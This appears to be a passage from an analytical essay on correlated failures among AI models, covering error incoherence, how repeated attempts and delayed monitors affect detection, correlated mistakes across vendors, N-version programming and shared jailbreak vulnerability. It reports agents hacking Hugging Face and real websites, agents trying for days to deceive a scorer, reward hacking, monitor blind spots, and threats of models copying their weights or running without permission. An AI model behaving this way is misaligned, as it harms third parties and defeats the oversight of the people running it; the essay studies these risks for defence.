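Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where every copy makes the same mistake, to 1, where the copies' mistakes differ randomly and their average answer is right.

"The Hot Mess of AI" reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no more coherent and sometimes less so. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

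Their measure has a direct connection to failure correlation. Copies share the bias, while each has its own scatter. When the errors of two copies are multiplied together and averaged over many runs, the scatter cancels and only Bias² remains. Over a range of tasks on which the biases average out to zero, the correlation between two copies' errors is therefore

ρ = 1 − incoherence.

An incoherence of 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, the formula for the variance of the number of failures implies that a thousand copies average out their failures only about as well as five independent ones. Averaging over more copies shrinks the random part of the error but not the systematic part. In the hypothetical case of the model that does worse safety research, random variation would dominate the individual results, but the bias would still add up across copies.

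The study also provides little evidence about hidden goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias and variance can be calculated only where there is a clear right answer. Their models also date from the summer of 2025. They recommend paying relatively more attention to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were attempting this, and many persisted for days.

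Communication may also make a group more coherent than its members. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from a model reduces the random part of its errors. Agents on the message board did something similar when they reproduced each other's discoveries before building on them. But they could also share a mistake. They spent days trying to deceive a scorer they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI was not using a scorer that did so.

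### Would anyone notice in time?

Anthropic's Risk Report gives another reason to doubt that shared misalignment would end in catastrophe. To do serious harm, a model would probably have to misbehave many times. Many of these attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and the monitors would probably detect at least one. Staff could then fix the problem.

Repetition can make even a weak monitor effective. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of detection, independently of the others. The chance of detecting at least one of 500 attempts is

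1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

When the attempts happen one after another, the monitor first detects one at about the hundredth attempt on average, and staff can prevent the rest. But if 500 copies meet the same trigger within an hour and the monitor's results arrive the next day, the chance of detecting at least one attempt is still 99.3%, but all 500 have already happened. This matters in practice because Anthropic's main monitoring system examines records after the event.

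Irreversible harm is a problem even when the attempts are spread out. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being detected and an independent 1% chance of doing permanent damage, the damage comes no later than the first detection in about half of cases. For this reason, Anthropic applies its argument from repeated attempts only to reversible threats and treats irreversible ones separately. It thinks the most likely irreversible threats are a model copying its own weights to outside computers and a model continuing to run inside the company without permission, and it expects to detect and contain both. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could reliably contain a capable model once it had escaped.

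The calculation also depends on the detections being independent, which fails if the monitor has a blind spot. An average detection rate of 1% per attempt can arise in very different ways:

| What lies behind the 1% | Chance of detecting at least one of 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has its own 1% chance of detection | 99.3% |
| There is a 10% chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of misbehaviour, in which case it catches 10% of attempts | 10% |
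| There is a 1% chance that the monitor can recognise it, in which case it catches every attempt | 1% |

In the last two rows, extra attempts barely help because they repeat the same test of the same monitor. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor its other Claude models, so a shared blind spot is more plausible than with monitors from another model family. A second stage then filters out false alarms. According to Mowshowitz, it cuts them by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine detections. He considers this tolerable if the losses are random and a serious problem if they follow a pattern.

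Wijk and colleagues ran into a version of this difficulty in their investigation. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

Detection helps only if people act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Two weeks later, the company did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also missed warning signs. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation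 in which its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

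## Whether using different models helps, and what sharing one model makes easier

If copies of one model share its flaws, one precaution is to use models from different developers. This helps less the more often those models fail on the same cases.

### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so random mistakes would match a third of the time. The average was 60%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, it was 42%, against 13% for random mistakes.

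Using models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only modestly. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about seven points, and sharing an architecture added about eight. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so an operator may find it hard to get two accurate models that make different mistakes.

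These figures describe what happens when both models are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, which matters more to someone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their failures are independent, both fail on 4% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy, with a 2% failure rate for each model, and half are hard, with a 38% failure rate. Each model still fails on 20% overall, but both fail on about 7.2%, even if question difficulty is the only thing connecting their failures.

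Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a general formula for this effect. If a(x) and b(x) are the two systems' chances of failing on case x, and neither affects the other, then

P(both fail) = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b).

In the example, the first term is 4% and the covariance is 3.24%. The failure correlation ρ is about 0.2.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that measurements of excessive agreement between models depend heavily on whether the analyst accounts for question difficulty. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

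This does not settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost independent when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but the correlation among them reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of joint failure as independence. They couldn't decide between the two explanations for HELM, but on Hugging Face they found that models clustered by developer, which they take as evidence of some monoculture.

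When an operator's two models fail together, the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is a shared origin, a model with a different origin should help. If the cases are hard for every model, the operator needs a different kind of check.

### Programs written separately

Long before language models, software engineers addressed this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

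The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran every program on a million random tests. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

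Some programmers made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them.

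*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an initial screening. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

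Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Just under a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 tests each. That average is so close to the maximum of 419 that nearly all the remaining failures probably come from one cluster of programs with the same fault. The beta-factor model would predict this result, since voting removes individual mistakes but not shared ones.

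Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared different models with repeated use of one model more directly. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if solutions failed independently. Groups of five solutions achieved 44% of the expected improvement, raising average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. When all the solutions in a group came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of programming language or the wording of the instructions.

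A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy, but if 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote often favoured it.

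### How many attacks break a whole group

Attackers look for the cases where models fail, so agreement on ordinary questions is only a rough guide to security. A transfer rate is more relevant, but it doesn't show whether different attacks break the same models. Suppose two attacks each break three of six models, for an average success rate of 50%. If both break the same three, the other three withstand both attacks, but if there is no overlap, all six are broken.

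Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count the attacks needed to break a group of models. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. If one attack breaks four of six models and another breaks the other two, the value for breaking all six is 2/6, or about 0.33. The value for breaking two-thirds of them is 1/6, because the first attack is enough. A low value means that a few attacks can break many of the models.

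For language models, finding the smallest set of attacks that breaks them all is impractical. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. This gives an upper limit on the number of attacks needed, since a better search might find a smaller set.

They measured two groups of open models before and after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group, over 100 harmful requests:

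| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

An attacker needed about three attacks for the six original models, so even these were far from independent targets. After both rounds of training, the attacker needed fewer than two.

This fits the earlier evidence that distillation makes attacks transfer more easily, but the design doesn't separate the effect of a shared teacher from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning can weaken each model's safeguards, and weaker models can be broken with fewer attacks, even if they share no particular weakness. A model that answered the harmful request without any attack also counted as broken. The six original models had received no safety training, so some may have failed to give harmful answers because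 they followed instructions badly, which training on a better model's outputs could have fixed.

In a separate group of ten small models, the systemic robustness score fell by 15.0% while individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that the systemic score is more sensitive, but a gap like this can arise even when the models share no weakness. Suppose each attack has an independent 20% chance of breaking any given model, so individual robustness is 80%. If individual robustness then falls by 5.3%, to about 76%, the average number of random attacks needed to break nine of the ten models falls from about 9 to 7.5, or by almost 20%.

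Their experiment with small models that recognise handwritten digits is better evidence for a shared weakness. They trained 20 models on one teacher's labels, and the number of attacks needed fell substantially, although the models' individual robustness did not noticeably change. But all 20 trained on the same images, which could have made them more alike regardless of the teacher. A cleaner experiment would give each model a different teacher and keep the amount and type of training the same. If the number of attacks fell just as far, the shared teacher would not be the cause.

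### Shared data and shared safety methods

Ghanem points out that switching vendors changes the training procedure and perhaps the model's ancestry, but usually not the public text and code in its training data. He recommends measuring independence for each pair of systems by comparing how often the checker misses flaws the builder introduced with how often it misses flaws from other sources. A different kind of checker, such as a program that tests code against fixed rules, can restore independence for the faults it covers.

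Shared failures are particularly hard to remove when they come from gaps in the training data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether a developer can train several models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same case. This is sometimes possible when the failures come from randomness in training. But if the data contain no example of some rare kind of case, every model may fail on it. If a kind of case makes up one in 1,000 examples and the developer collects 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them is of this kind. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and training more models on the original data would not help.

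Safety methods add little to each other if they fail in the same cases, like the three AI checkers that missed the same faults. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. It tentatively concludes that many of these failures would affect several techniques. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure correlations.

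A less reliable technique can be the better addition if its failures overlap less with those of the existing technique. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique fails 5% of the time, always in cases where the first also fails, both fail together 5% of the time. If the second technique instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together 3% of the time.

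### The case for sharing

Using different models makes deployments less likely to fail all at once, but it causes more failures overall if it means moving some deployments to worse models. At the success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition, 1,000 attempts on deployments of Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about 5 times, while the same attempts split evenly between Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro would succeed about 45 times.

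Sharing one model also concentrates the work of finding flaws. Suppose ten security teams each have a 10% chance per month of finding a serious flaw in the model they study. If each team studies a different model, finding each flaw takes ten months on average. If they all study the same model and work independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one finds the flaw in a given month, and the average wait is about a month and a half. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then repair the flaw for every customer at once, whereas ten developers with different models would each have to find and repair their own.

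But attackers can also concentrate on a shared model. If attackers and security teams work equally fast, attackers find a flaw first about half the time, whether everyone studies one model or both sides split evenly across ten. With 1,000 deployments, the expected number exposed is 500 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 500 if they all share one model and about 160 if they are spread evenly over ten. Sharing lowers the expected damage only if it helps defenders more than attackers, for example because one well-funded developer can pay for far more testing than ten small ones.

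A repair to a shared model may not reach every deployment, because developers can't force an update on customers who have downloaded the weights. Retraining a model to remove one flaw may also introduce another, which the update would then spread to every deployment that receives it, much as one maintenance procedure could have disabled both generators in the NRC's example. Releasing updates to a few customers first reduces this risk but leaves the others exposed to the old flaw for longer.

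Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend sharing on other grounds. Critics often compare shared algorithms to a single crop that one disease can wipe out, but Hedden and Raghavan think this analogy proves little without a closer look at what shared algorithms do. Their main example is hiring. Even if every firm uses the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm can still get a job at another, because the next firm can hire the first firm's second choice. As long as the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm.

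Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exclusion does not apply to security, because the number of failures is not fixed. A job that one candidate loses goes to another, but a successful attack on one deployment doesn't spare a different one. The comparison with crops therefore fits security better, and they note that similar analogies apply to computer security. Their point about detection applies more easily, since it resembles the case for concentrated testing.

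One objection to a shared algorithm is that it wastes information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each hire one person, using either their own ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet they would hire better people on average if each used its own. If the shared ranking underrates a good candidate, both firms make the same mistake, whereas a separate ranking gives the candidate another chance. Similarly, every operator of an AI system could sensibly choose the best model and leave the whole group more exposed than it needs to be.

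Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single algorithm could combine many others. In their simulations, firms that shared an average of all their estimates chose better candidates than firms that each used their own, and both did better than firms that shared a single estimate. However, the simulations assume that the firms' errors are independent, and Hedden and Raghavan admit this is unrealistic. The combined algorithm would also be a new shared component with faults of its own.

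### Backups from other providers

A second provider is most useful when the main one stops working. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time. It hardly matters here how similar the two models are, because different companies run them. An outage at a cloud company that hosts both could still take them down together.

An operator who notices a flaw in the main model and switches to a backup may find the same flaw there. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, the second model fails on 20% of all questions but on 36% of those the first gets wrong. The overlap may be greater for attacks, especially if the backup is the weaker model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that broke robust models often worked on weaker ones.

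Running both models all the time and comparing their answers would reveal more. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that worked this way. The Airbus A310 had two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because it had a safe state to fall back on.

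Comparing two models' answers misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. At the average rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM, this would happen on 60% of the questions both models get wrong, and the other 40% would show up as disagreements. Someone would then have to check each disagreement or accept a delay, and many would be false alarms in which the main model was right. Comparison is also much less useful for protecting secrets. If both models can read the same confidential file, an attacker needs to fool only one of them, and the secret may be out before the operator compares their answers.
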